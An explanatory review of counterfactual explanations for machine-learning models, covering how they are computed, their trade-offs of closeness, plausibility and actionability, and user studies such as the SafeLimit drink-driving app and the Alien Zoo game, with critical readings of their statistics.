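# Counterfactual explanations as an aid to human decisions and to debugging models: what the studies show

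## What a counterfactual explanation is and how its usefulness is measured

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to an input that would have changed a model's output. Suppose a bank's software turns down a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year. A counterfactual explanation is that the software would have approved the same applicant at £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) used this example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* to introduce the method in the form most later work has adopted.

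A model here is a program that has learned from past cases to turn a description of a new case into a verdict or a score. The description is a list of features, such as income, age, or the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Large models contain millions of adjustable numbers, and a lay person can't tell from reading them why a particular loan was refused. Researchers in explainable AI look for ways around this problem. One popular family of methods, feature attribution, scores how much each input feature contributed to an output. A counterfactual explanation instead describes how the output depends on the facts of the case. A person can use one without understanding the model, and a company can provide one without letting outsiders inspect the model.

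Some researchers give counterfactual explanations to people who must predict, learn or decide something, and measure whether the explanations help them do it better. Others give them to people who build models and want to find faults in their models. Showing that the explanations help people decide is poor evidence that they help people debug, because the tasks, users and measures all differ.

### The formula

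Call the query case x. It is the actual input whose output somebody wants explained. The model f gives it the output f(x), and the question is what would have produced a different output, y′. The counterfactual x′ is the solution of an optimisation problem, which Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn’t happen, why would I change my decision?*, write in this way:

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′, subject to f(x′) = y′

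Here d measures the distance between two inputs as a single number. The condition f(x′) = y′ limits the search to inputs that get the desired output, and the minimisation picks the one nearest to x. A model's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its output switches from one class to another. Solving the problem amounts to moving from x to that boundary by the shortest route and stopping as soon as the output changes.

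Wachter and colleagues' own version looks different because they wanted something a computer could solve with standard tools:

minimise over x′, and maximise over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term measures how far the output still is from the target, and λ sets how much that gap counts. When λ is small, the best x′ stays near the query case and misses the target. As λ grows, x′ moves until its output is as near to y′ as the user requires. As λ tends to infinity, the two formulas agree. The search works like training a neural network, except that it holds the model's weights fixed and adjusts the data. It can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, so Wachter and colleagues run it several times from random starting points and keep the best result.

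By definition, a counterfactual explanation describes only the model. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a person who trusts somebody because he is a Capricorn. It is true that she would not have trusted him under another star sign, even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty. Likewise, it can be true that a higher income would have changed a credit model's decision, whether or not a higher income makes people repay.

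### One refused loan, three closest changes

A lender approves an application if

2 × income (in tens of thousands of pounds) + years in current job − 3 × missed payments ≥ 10

An applicant earns £40,000, has spent three years in her job and has missed one payment. Her score is 8 + 3 − 3 = 8, two points short of the 10 she needs. An income of £50,000 or five years in the job would bring her to 10, and a record without the missed payment would bring her to 11. Each is a correct counterfactual explanation of the refusal, but it is not obvious which is the closest.

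Which change is smallest depends on how distance is measured. In raw units, income moves by 1, time in the job by 2 and missed payments by 1, so the changes in income and missed payments tie for smallest. But that tie depends on the choice to count income in tens of thousands. If income is counted in thousands and its weight in the rule is reduced from 2 to 0.2, the lender makes the same decision in every case, but the income change now measures 10, so the change in missed payments is the smallest.

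Wachter and colleagues deal with this by dividing each change by how much the feature typically varies. Their yardstick is the median absolute deviation (MAD): take each person's distance from the median value, then take the median of those distances. Summed over the features k, the distance becomes

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

The units cancel. What now matters is who else has applied, as three invented pools of applicants show.

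| MAD of income, years in job, missed payments | Income up by 1 | Years in job up by 2 | Missed payments down by 1 | Closest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | earn £50,000 |
| 1, 4, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | five years in the job |
| 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | no missed payment |

The rule and the applicant are the same in every row. Only the other applicants differ, and the explanation changes with them. In the bottom row, the explanation describes the model accurately, but the applicant cannot act on it because the closest change would require her to go back and make a payment she missed.

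Straight-line (Euclidean) distance gives a stranger answer. It squares each change before adding them, so it favours several small changes over one large one. In raw units, the nearest point the lender would approve has an income of about £42,900, 3.14 years in the job and 0.57 missed payments.

Real data produce the same oddities. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, entrance exam score and race. They then searched for changes that would have given each of five students an exactly average prediction. One student had a grade-point average of 3.7, an exam score of 48 and a better than average prediction. Under the plain squared Euclidean distance, the nearest counterfactual lowered the exam score to 45.9 and the grade-point average to −1.6. Adjusting for the spread of each feature changed these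 values to 33.1 and 3.5. The MAD-weighted distance left the grade-point average unchanged and lowered the exam score to 32.4. Race was coded as 0 or 1, but the search returned values of 0.3 and −1.0 until the researchers restricted it to 0 or 1.

### Why closeness is not enough

Because of results like these, researchers often want counterfactuals to be sparse as well as close, meaning that they change few features. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (2021) argues that people can act more easily on a few changes than on many, even if each of the few is larger. The MAD-weighted distance favours sparsity by itself, because when features can vary smoothly, minimising it tends to put the whole change on the feature that gains the most points per unit of distance.

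A plausible counterfactual resembles real data, even if it isn't the closest one to the original. The need for plausibility is clearest with images, where a change to the pixels too slight for a person to notice can switch a classifier's label. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and Wachter and colleagues observed that, with a suitable distance measure, finding one is the same mathematical problem as finding a counterfactual. The altered picture is extremely close to the original, but a person learns nothing from comparing the two. Tables of data raise a similar problem. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that people would find it hard to trust a combination of features unlike any in the classifier's training data.

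Making a counterfactual more plausible also takes it further from the query case. Altmeyer (2026) explains in *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI* that a more plausible counterfactual moves towards typical members of the desired class, which lie in a different region from the query case.

A counterfactual is actionable if it changes only what a person can change, and only within a possible range. *counterfactuals* (2023), which describes a software package for generating these explanations, gives country of birth as an example of a feature that should not be changed. Actionability is also a matter of degree, since the refused applicant can reach five years in her job, but only by waiting two years. It matters most for recourse, which is what a person affected by a decision can do to obtain a different one.

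Even an actionable change can fail, because features depend on one another. Suppose the applicant raises her income to £50,000 by changing employers. Her time in the job drops to zero and her score to 10 + 0 − 3 = 7, lower than before she took the advice. She would now need £65,000. The counterfactual was true, but it assumed that her time in the job would stay the same. Wachter and colleagues knew that their method ignores such dependencies, but argued that an accurate causal model is very hard to build and harder to explain to lay people, and that counterfactuals can be useful without one, for instance to somebody checking whether the lender holds wrong data about them.

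One response is to give several counterfactuals, so that an applicant who sees all three changes can choose among them. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) describes how the DiCE algorithm generates such sets, keeping each counterfactual close to the query case while penalising similarity between them. Diversity can also reduce closeness. The paper that introduced DiCE, *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019), found that on non-linear models its diverse sets lay further from the query case than those from methods based only on proximity. On linear models, where DiCE was compared with a different method, the extra diversity did not reduce closeness.

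A credit case in *Counterfactual Explanations Using Optimization With Constraint Learning* (2022) shows most of these conflicts. When closeness was the main goal, the search proposed several changes at once, including a negative credit amount. The researchers then added requirements for sparsity, diversity and actionability, one after another, but the results still did not look like real applicants. A further constraint that kept the search near the training data made the results more realistic, but they changed more features and were farther from the query case.

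Which of these properties to prioritize depends on the explanation's purpose. In the law school experiment, the counterfactuals for the two Black students changed their race to white. This is worthless as advice, but it is the experiment's most important evidence about the network because it shows that the predictions depended on race. A rule against altering immutable features would have hidden this. However, as Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, since it describes only some of the facts on which the output depends.

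Altmeyer has a related worry about plausibility. Researchers can generally find plausible counterfactuals even for a fragile model trained only for accuracy. If these counterfactuals do not reflect what the model has learned, they give people unwarranted confidence in it. He therefore wants faithfulness to the model to take priority over plausibility.

### Why researchers expected counterfactuals to suit people

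Wachter and colleagues thought that a person subject to an automated decision might want to understand it, contest it, or get a better one next time, and that a short statement of what would have changed the decision could serve all three aims. They argued this from the form of the explanation, and the psychological support came mostly from other work.

Much of it came from Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, who surveyed more than 250 social science publications on how people explain things to each other. His main finding was that people who ask why P happened want to know why P happened rather than some Q they had expected. Philosophers call Q the foil, and what counts as a good answer depends on it. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door if the alternative was to leave it shut, but a poor one if the alternative was to turn on the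 air conditioning, since her being hot explains both. Contrastive answers can also be short. An explanation of why a program labelled a picture as a beetle rather than a spider can mention the six legs and leave out the wings and eyes. Miller concluded that lay people would find contrastive explanations more intuitive and more valuable.

That hypothesis is reasonable, but it concerns contrastive explanations, which are not quite the same as counterfactual ones. Miller himself distinguishes a foil, which is an outcome that did not occur, from a counterfactual, which in his sense is a case in which the cause did not occur. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) criticizes researchers for often conflating the two kinds of explanation. A doctor who wonders why a program recommends one treatment rather than another wants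 to know how the two treatments differ for this patient. Learning that the recommendation would have changed had the patient been four years younger may or may not help the doctor understand that difference.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) described contrastive explanation as worth pursuing, partly because explaining one case is simpler than explaining a whole model, but noted that philosophers still dispute how useful contrastive theories are. Byrne (2019), in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, warned that some counterfactuals aid human understanding more than others. She proposed that designers be guided by the counterfactuals people create themselves.

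In 2021 Keane and colleagues surveyed 117 papers on counterfactual explanation and found that only 36 of them (31%) reported any user study. Only 21% of the papers tested a specific method with users. Of the 100 distinct methods in the survey, about 7% had user studies that addressed the method's particular properties. Many of the user studies had too few participants or unsuitable statistics, and the proportion of papers with user studies was falling as the field grew. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) repeats the 7% figure and concludes that nobody knows which of these methods, if any, generates explanations that people find plausible.

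Views on sparsity, or how few features a counterfactual should change, rested more on intuition than on evidence. Most papers named no ideal number of changed features. Of the few that did, some chose one or two and others chose numbers from 8 to 30. A group at the University of Ulm varied the number and found that the people they asked preferred two or three changes to one.

### Who uses the explanation, and what counts as help

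The refused applicant is affected by the decision and needs a change that she can make. A loan officer who sees the model's advice and then decides for himself cannot change the applicant's income and has no reason to. According to Yacoby and colleagues, a counterfactual might instead give him a sense of how sensitive the model is. If a trivial change would have reversed the advice, he may give it less weight.

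Finally, a developer wants to know whether the model relies on the right features, and for this purpose the most useful counterfactual may be one that nobody could act on. For example, if changing only the background of a photograph makes a classifier change its answer from one animal to another, the classifier has probably learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid bearing on the task.

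What researchers measure varies as much as the users do. Some test whether people can predict the model's output for new cases. For example, they might tell a participant that £50,000 would have been enough for the refused applicant, then ask whether the lender would approve a person with £50,000, two years in the job and one missed payment. This person's score is 9 and the lender would refuse, but it would be natural for the participant to say yes.

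Other experiments measure decision accuracy, which is whether the person's own final judgement is right by some outside standard, such as whether the borrower later repaid. Someone can predict a model's output accurately and still decide badly. For example, a loan officer may know exactly what a bad model will recommend and make the wrong decision by following it.

Appropriate reliance means following a model's advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means following the advice when it is wrong. To measure either, researchers need cases where they know the model is wrong, and they often include some deliberately.

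Satisfaction and trust are the easiest outcomes to measure, because a questionnaire is enough, but they are the weakest evidence that an explanation helps. Yacoby and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which explanations raised people's trust in incorrect recommendations, so a participant can report a better experience while making a worse decision.

In debugging studies, researchers can instead plant a fault in a model, see whether developers who are given the explanation find the fault, and then check whether the repaired model performs better.

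### Compared with what?

The size of any gain from an explanation depends on the comparison group, which does not see the explanation. In a hypothetical experiment, people judge 100 loan applications each, and the model's advice is right on 80 of them.

| Group | Followed right advice (of 80) | Followed wrong advice (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | – | – | 65 |
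| Advice alone | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Advice with feature attributions | 74 | 17 | 77 |
| Advice with counterfactuals | 76 | 16 | 80 |

There are only two possible verdicts, so rejecting wrong advice means deciding correctly. The group with advice alone gets 70 + 10 = 80 right, and the group with counterfactuals also gets 76 + 4 = 80 right.

A researcher who compares the counterfactual group with the people who had no help can report a gain of 15 points, but all of it comes from the model's advice. The AI-only control group sees the model's prediction without any explanation. The marginal gain is what the explanation adds over that advice alone, and here it is zero. The counterfactual group does score three points higher than the group given feature attributions, but this is because the attributions made people do worse than with advice alone.

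Counterfactuals can change people's decisions even when the marginal gain is zero. The people who saw them followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, and over-reliance rose from 10 cases in 20 to 16. The benefit of following more right advice happened to cancel the harm of following more wrong advice. With a less accurate model, the harm would have been larger.

Experiments also use different scales, such as cases out of 100, points on a quiz or ratings from one to seven. To compare results across them, researchers use the standardised mean difference (SMD), which is the difference between two groups' means divided by their pooled standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their group's average, and pooling combines the spread of both groups into one figure. The SMD expresses a gain as a multiple of the ordinary variation between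 people. If scores follow a bell curve, an SMD of 0.3 means that the average member of the better group scores above about 62% of the other group, where 50% would mean no difference. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Meta-analysts, who pool the results of many experiments, rely on the standardized mean difference (SMD). It corrects for differences in scale between experiments, but not for differences in what counterfactuals are compared with. If the standard deviation in the invented loan experiment is 10, the SMD for counterfactuals is 1.5 against no help, 0.3 against feature attributions and 0 against the advice alone.

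## Predicting the verdicts of a drink-driving app

In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) measured how much explanations helped people predict a model's decisions. They asked 127 people, recruited online, to predict the verdicts of SafeLimit, a simulated phone app that judges whether somebody who has been drinking is over the legal limit to drive.

SafeLimit uses the Widmark equation, a common way to estimate blood alcohol. The equation usually divides the amount of alcohol drunk by body weight times a factor that is smaller for women than for men, then subtracts what the body has cleared in the meantime. The researchers' version used five features: units of alcohol, weight, time spent drinking, gender, and whether the stomach was full or empty. They set the limit at 0.08%. The instructions listed the features but didn't include a formula.

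### One case in three wordings

The researchers generated 2,000 imaginary drinkers and drew cases from them at random. In each case they changed one feature step by step (one unit of alcohol, 15 minutes or 15 kg at a time) until the verdict flipped. For gender and stomach fullness they swapped the value. If no change to the feature flipped the verdict, they discarded the case and drew another. The final set had 80 cases, 16 for each feature, half over the limit and half under. Each case's counterfactual changed exactly one feature.

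Participants began with 40 training cases. For each they saw a table of the five values, chose "over", "under" or "don't know", and then saw the right answer with a sentence beside it. One case was Sarah, a woman of 64 kg who drank four units in 90 minutes on a full stomach. The app puts her over the limit. What a participant read next depended on the group:

| Group | Sentence shown with the verdict |
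|---|---|
| Counterfactual (41 people) | If Sarah had drunk 3 units instead of 4, she would have been under the limit. |
| Causal (43 people) | Sarah is over the limit because she drank 4 units. |
| Control (43 people) | Sarah is over the limit. |

The control group's sentence only repeats the verdict, so the group is an AI-only control. The counterfactual is a point counterfactual because it gives one altered value rather than an interval covering every amount up to three units.

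Participants then saw 40 test cases without verdicts or explanations. Half of them trained on one set of cases and took the test on the other, and the rest did the reverse, so an easier set could not favour either phase.

Warren and her colleagues expected the counterfactual group to do best. They reasoned from psychology that people who hear a counterfactual think of both what happened and what might have happened instead, while people who hear a causal statement think only of what happened. In an eye-tracking experiment they cite, people looked at one picture when they heard a causal statement and at several when they heard a counterfactual. The second possibility gives people more to reason with, but it also takes effort. Lage and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, had found that people were slower and less accurate at judging whether changing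 an input would change a system's recommendation than at predicting the recommendation.

### About four more right answers in eighty

| Group | Accuracy | Right answers out of 80 | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 50.9 | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 49.1 | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 47.2 | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The accuracy figures cover both phases. The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the control group, by 4.6 percentage points (p = 0.003), or about 3.7 more right answers out of 80. The causal group scored between the two, and Warren and colleagues found no significant difference between it and either the counterfactual group (p = 0.245) or the control group (p = 0.186). So there is decent evidence that counterfactuals were better than no explanation, but no good evidence that they were better than causal explanations.

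None of the groups did very well. Half of the 80 cases were over the limit, so a person who answered "over" every time would have got 40 right. The control group, who had only the verdicts and what they already knew about drinking to go on, got about 47 right, and the group shown counterfactuals got about three or four more.

The gap between the groups was about the same in training as in the test. This is mildly encouraging, because participants saw no explanations during the test. In training, they saw the explanation for a case only after answering, so any lead there must also have come from earlier cases.

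The preprint reports a standardised mean difference of d = 0.22 between the counterfactual and control groups, which does not fit its other figures. The two means are 0.636 and 0.590, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.08, so the difference should be 0.046 / 0.08, or about 0.57. A difference of 0.22 also could not have been significant with groups of 41 and 43, because it would give a t statistic of about 1, and significance requires about 2 even before correcting for several comparisons. The preprint's effect sizes for satisfaction and trust do follow from the means and standard deviations beside them, so only this number seems to be wrong. One guess is that somebody divided by the standard deviation of scores on single features, which rest on eight cases each and vary much more.

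Anyone pooling this experiment with others needs the right figure, because 0.22 is a small effect by the usual convention and 0.57 a medium one. It is safest to start from the means. The gain is 3.7 answers whichever figure is right, and it counts as a medium effect because the participants' scores varied so little.

### Satisfaction and trust

After the test, participants filled in two questionnaires of eight statements each, one about their satisfaction with the explanations and one about their trust in the app. A typical satisfaction statement was that the explanation helped them understand how the app works. Participants rated each statement from 1 to 5, so a total of 24 is neutral.

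The group given counterfactual explanations reported higher satisfaction (d = 0.76) and trust (d = 0.88) than the group given causal explanations, although the two groups had predicted the app's verdicts about equally well. Warren and colleagues worry that if people prefer one kind of explanation without learning more from it, they may come to trust a system they don't understand. The researchers connect this with an older finding, the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people tend to think they understand how everyday mechanisms work much better than they do.

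The worry is reasonable, but the control group's ratings make it less clear that this experiment supports it. Counterfactuals did not score significantly higher than the bare verdict on satisfaction (p = 0.369) or trust (p = 0.101). The control group had read "Sarah is over the limit" and forty sentences like it, but no explanations. When the researchers asked how satisfying "the explanation" was, this group still rated it slightly above neutral. The group given causal explanations was the least satisfied. Warren and colleagues suggest that "because she drank 4 units" adds nothing to what people can already see in the table, whereas a counterfactual at least gives them a new number.

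Participants liked counterfactual explanations much better than causal ones, but the counterfactuals were hardly more useful for predicting the app's verdicts. They were more useful than no explanation, though not detectably better liked.

Calculated from the means and standard deviations, the counterfactual group's lead over the control group was about 0.29 on satisfaction and 0.44 on trust. With only about 42 people per group, differences of that size can easily go undetected. Warren and colleagues also ran a test for trend, which found a consistent order across the questionnaire statements, from highest to lowest, of counterfactual, control, causal. On trust, the order held for all eight statements. But the same people answered all eight, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. A group that happened to contain a few more trusting people would score higher on most of them.

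### Features with two values

Warren and colleagues also asked whether people treat categorical features differently from continuous ones. They suspected that people do, although most methods for generating counterfactuals treat the two kinds alike. In this study, gender and stomach fullness were categorical, with two values each, while units, weight and duration were continuous and could take many values.

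People did do better on the categorical features. Between training and test, accuracy rose for gender (d = 0.50) and stomach fullness (d = 0.39) but did not change significantly for any of the continuous features. In the test phase, participants were far more accurate on gender than on weight or duration (d = 0.96 for each). They were also more accurate on stomach fullness than on weight or duration, by a smaller margin, though they had not been in training.

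The data do not show that counterfactuals about categorical features are easier to understand, although Warren and colleagues describe the finding in roughly those terms in the preprint's abstract. If the explanations had caused the advantage for categorical features, it should have been larger in the groups that got explanations than in the control group. The researchers tested for such a difference, called an interaction, and found none (p = 0.335 for explanation by feature, and p = 0.288 when they added the phase). As far as the experiment could detect, the control group had the same advantage without seeing any explanations. Warren and colleagues accept this in their discussion, where they attribute the improvement to practice with the cases.

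The researchers' explanation is that simpler features are easier to keep track of. In the materials, duration took 60 different values, weight 36, units four, and gender and stomach fullness two each. Accuracy in the test rose roughly in that order.

The way the researchers chose the cases suggests a less interesting reason why accuracy rose only for gender and stomach fullness, and why it rose even without an explanation. They kept a gender case only if swapping the person's gender flipped the verdict. Since a woman reaches a higher blood alcohol level than a man of the same weight who drinks the same amount, every woman in these cases was over the limit and every man was under it. Likewise, everybody in the stomach cases with an empty stomach was over, and everybody with a full one was under. The test screens also told participants which feature to consider, so somebody who had picked up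 "women over, men under" could get every gender case right without reading the rest of the table. No such rule works for weight, since a person of 70 kg may be on either side of the limit.

Researchers have nevertheless continued to use the distinction. Warren, Byrne and Keane (2023) put it in the title of *Categorical and continuous features in counterfactual explanations of AI systems*, and an extended version appeared in a journal in 2024. Warren, Smyth and Keane, in *“Better” Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand*, proposed a method for generating counterfactuals that uses categorical features. Warren's doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), describes two further user experiments, with 136 and 211 participants. She concludes from all three experiments that people understand explanations about categorical features more readily, and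 that counterfactuals "slightly improve upon" causal explanations. She evaluated the method itself against other algorithms on computational benchmarks. A direct test would give some people counterfactuals about categorical features and others counterfactuals about continuous ones, for the same cases, and compare how well each group then predicts the model's decisions.

### Past, future and the direction of the question

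If counterfactuals help because they describe an alternative, an alternative set in the future might help just as much. *Counterfactual Explanations for Prediction and Diagnosis in XAI* (Dai et al., 2022) compares counterfactuals with prefactuals, which describe how an outcome could be different in the future. "If the farmer had used more fertiliser, the grass would have grown well" is a counterfactual, and "if the farmer uses more fertiliser, the grass will grow well" is the matching prefactual.

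Two experiments, with 243 participants in all, tested prediction and diagnosis. The first used a simulated app that forecasts grass growth on dairy farms, and the second moved the same kind of problem to an alien planet, where participants could have no prior knowledge of the grass. For some questions, participants predicted the outcome the app would report from given causes, and for others they diagnosed which cause the app would infer from a given outcome.

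The two kinds of explanation helped equally, but participants were more accurate at diagnosing causes than at predicting outcomes. This complicates any general claim about how well people understand a model, since someone may be able to say why the grass grew badly and still do worse at forecasting next month's growth.

An older experiment also counts against the idea that counterfactuals help more than other explanations. *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems* (Lim, Dey and Avrahami, 2009) tested several kinds of explanation, including what-if explanations. According to Warren and colleagues, explanations improved prediction and diagnosis compared with none, but what-if explanations did not do appreciably better than the other kinds.

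### The same app with the labels changed

Most adults already have opinions about alcohol, so a good score on SafeLimit might reflect what people know about drinking more than what they have learned about the app. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for artificial intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) tested for this by giving some participants SafeLimit and others ChemSafe, an invented app that judges whether a chemical is safe to handle. ChemSafe kept SafeLimit's numbers and logic but changed the labels, so that units of alcohol became pH and body weight became an occupational exposure limit.

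The paper reports four experiments, whose samples add up to 720 people (the abstract gives 731). All four compared counterfactual with causal explanations, and none had a control group that received no explanations. The explanations were vaguer than in the earlier work. A counterfactual might mention "more units of alcohol" without saying how many, and the causal version would refer to "few units".

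In the experiment closest to the original, 177 people read 16 cases with verdicts and explanations, rated how helpful each explanation was, and then predicted the app's verdict on 16 new cases. They rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones, but their predictions were equally accurate with either (p = 0.71), and they were equally confident. So the helpfulness ratings again did not match how much people learned, this time with each explanation rated separately.

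Familiarity had a much larger effect than wording. Participants correctly predicted 66% of SafeLimit's verdicts and 56% of ChemSafe's, where guessing would give 50%. Knowing something about alcohol added ten percentage points, about twice what counterfactuals added over the plain verdict in the 2022 experiment. However, the two experiments used different samples and cases, and the cases in this one all lay close to the limit.

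Celar and Byrne then reversed every verdict the app gave and adjusted the explanations to match, so that an explanation might claim that fewer drinks would have put somebody over the limit. Another 184 people read 16 of these cases and then predicted the app's verdicts on new ones. With SafeLimit, they matched the app 42% of the time. There were only two possible answers, so in the other 58% of cases they gave the verdict that the Widmark equation supports, even though they had just seen the app get 16 cases in a row wrong. With ChemSafe, where they had no prior knowledge to use, they matched the app 52% of the time, close to guessing. Counterfactual and causal explanations again led to equally accurate predictions.

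In a familiar domain, a person can predict a correct model's verdicts fairly well from knowledge of the subject alone. A score of 63.6% therefore doesn't measure how much of the app's logic people had grasped. This doesn't undermine the comparison between groups in the 2022 experiment, since all three groups knew about alcohol.

### When people decide for themselves

Counterfactuals did better than causal explanations in one of the four experiments. Celar and Byrne asked 173 people to imagine that each new case described them, and to choose whether they would be prepared to drive (or, with ChemSafe, to handle the chemical). A choice counted as accurate if it agreed with the app's verdict, and the app's verdicts were again correct. The counterfactual group made more accurate choices, by a small but significant margin. Celar and Byrne think this is because people use counterfactuals in daily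 life to plan what to do next, and so benefit more from them when the decision is their own.

The result would be important if it held up, because it would suggest that the gap between how much people like counterfactuals and how much they learn from them closes once they have a personal stake. But the advantage was uneven, with counterfactuals doing clearly better on eight of the 16 cases and causal explanations on six. When the researchers split the cases by verdict, the counterfactual group was about 15 percentage points more accurate where it was safe to go ahead and about 8 points less accurate where it was dangerous, going by the midpoints of the confidence intervals.

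Celar and Byrne think this happens because people pay most attention when an explanation mentions the bad outcome. The counterfactual explanation mentions it when the driver is under the limit ("would have been over the limit if..."), and the causal explanation mentions it when the driver is over. This may be right, but the participants made their choices about new cases without explanations, so it isn't obvious why the verdict on a new case should determine which kind of earlier explanation helps.

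A simpler explanation may be that the counterfactual group just became readier to say yes. That would make them right more often when the person was fit to drive and wrong more often when the person was not, which is the pattern in the data. The total score went up because correct yeses increased more than mistaken ones. The group may also have become somewhat better at telling the cases apart, but the higher total is a poor summary of that improvement. The score counts driving over the limit and taking a taxi unnecessarily as equal mistakes, although driving over the limit is worse.

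Another 186 people made their own choices after seeing the app that was always wrong. They agreed with it on 43% of the alcohol cases and 53% of the chemical ones, and the kind of explanation made no significant difference. The advantage for counterfactuals therefore appeared only when the app was right.

### Insulin doses

Van der Waa and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, tested contrastive explanations, which are closely related to counterfactuals. The explanations came from a simulated app that advises people with diabetes on insulin doses. Some participants saw contrastive rules, others contrastive examples, and a control group saw no explanation.

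Warren and colleagues report that neither kind of explanation made people better than the control group at predicting the right dose. Participants also tended to follow the app's advice when it was wrong. Yet those who saw the rules rated their understanding of the system higher than the control group did. This is the clearest case of the problem that the drink-driving experiment only suggested, because the control group here had no explanation.

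The participants who saw rules were partly right about their own understanding, because they did get better at identifying which feature had decided the app's advice. But prediction also requires knowing how large a change in that feature would alter the dose. A counterfactual about Sarah's drinking has a similar limit, since it locates the boundary only for somebody like her.

Warren, Keane and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, suggest that findings have been mixed because researchers have used counterfactuals for tasks that don't suit them. That could be true of the insulin task, where the answer is a dose rather than a yes or no. It is harder to argue for SafeLimit, which had only five features and was never wrong in the 2022 experiment. Each of its counterfactuals changed a single feature, and nearly everybody knows something about drinking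 and driving. If counterfactuals suit any prediction task, they should suit this one, but they helped people get about four more answers right out of eighty.

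## Learning a task from counterfactual feedback

In the Alien Zoo, an online game, players choose the inputs themselves, see the result and try again, whereas people in the drink-driving experiments read about cases chosen for them and then answered questions. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023), in *Let's go to the Alien Zoo*, built the game to test whether counterfactuals help people learn something new. They chose the diet of aliens as the subject because nobody has any prior knowledge of it. Players gained far more from counterfactuals than the users of SafeLimit did, but the counterfactuals in this game also do more of the task for them.

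### Twelve rounds of feeding

A player starts with a pack of 20 aliens, called shubs. In each of twelve rounds, she chooses up to six leaves from each of five plants, which are drawn as the same leaf in different colours. About three seconds later, she sees whether the pack has grown or shrunk. The best players win a small bonus.

The result comes from a decision tree, a model that sorts inputs through a series of if-then questions. The researchers trained it on invented data to predict a growth rate from the five leaf counts. The game converts that rate into a change of between −10 and +10 shubs, but the pack can't fall below two.

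The researchers wrote two versions of the hidden rule. In the harder version, more leaves of plant 2 are better, up to five, but only if the diet also includes one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5. Plants 1 and 3 make no difference. The easier version drops the condition on plant 5. In both versions, this pattern no longer holds at six leaves of plant 2, so that players can't succeed by always choosing the maximum. A player choosing leaves at random would find the best diet about once in 57 rounds under the harder rule and once in 25 under the easier one.

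After every second round, the player sees a summary of her last two diets and their results. The control group sees only this summary, while the counterfactual group also sees, for each diet, an altered one that would have had a better result. The summary stays up for at least ten seconds before the next round. After the twelfth round, the player answers a questionnaire about which plants mattered, which didn't, and how helpful the feedback was.

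### Counterfactuals against no explanation

Kuhl and colleagues ran the harder version with 45 people and kept 39 for the analysis, 20 with counterfactuals and 19 without. The control group learned nothing, and by the last round all its players were down to the minimum of two shubs. The counterfactual group's packs grew during the game and were significantly larger than the control group's from round 9 onwards.

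The researchers then tried the easier version on 45 new people, 43 of whom were included in the analysis, to see whether players without explanations could learn the task. Some could, but the counterfactual group still did better, with a significant lead from round 5. The interaction between group and round, which measures whether the two groups' learning curves have different shapes, had a partial eta squared of 0.153 under the harder rule and 0.444 under the easier one. Partial eta squared is the share of variation that an effect accounts for after setting aside the other effects in the analysis. By convention, 0.14 or more is large.

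Counterfactual feedback improved players' feeding more than their knowledge of the rule. Players were asked which of the five plants mattered. Under the harder rule, the counterfactual group classified an average of 3.0 plants correctly and the control group 1.9. Guessing would give 2.5. Under the easier rule, the two groups did about equally well overall, although everyone in the counterfactual group identified plant 2 as one that mattered, compared with 57% of the control group.

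One likely reason is that a player can do well by copying the suggested diets. Suppose she feeds three leaves of plant 2 and two of plant 4, and learns from the feedback that four leaves of plant 2 would have been better. She enters that diet, and the next suggestion is five. She now has the best diet under the easier rule without having worked out the rule. The feedback continues throughout the game, so we can't tell from pack size whether a player understands the shubs or is following suggestions.

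The control group had no suggestions to follow, so comparing the groups is a fair test of whether counterfactual feedback is better than none. It doesn't show clearly whether the counterfactual form helped participants or whether they just benefited from seeing a good diet. A third group that saw a random good diet after every second round, unrelated to the one they had just chosen, would have helped to separate these explanations.

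Kuhl and colleagues offer a different reason why they found a benefit and earlier studies did not. They think people learn more when they act and get feedback than when they read one explanation after another, and they cite research on education to support this. This may well be part of the reason, but their control group was just as active as the other group and learned nothing under the harder rule.

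### Closest against plausible

The researchers had used an earlier version of the game to compare two ways of generating counterfactuals (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022, *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*). One group got the closest diet that would have had a better result. The other got plausible counterfactuals, which in this study had to be diets from the model's training data. The researchers expected the plausible ones to teach players more, because repeatedly seeing typical examples would give them a better picture of the data.

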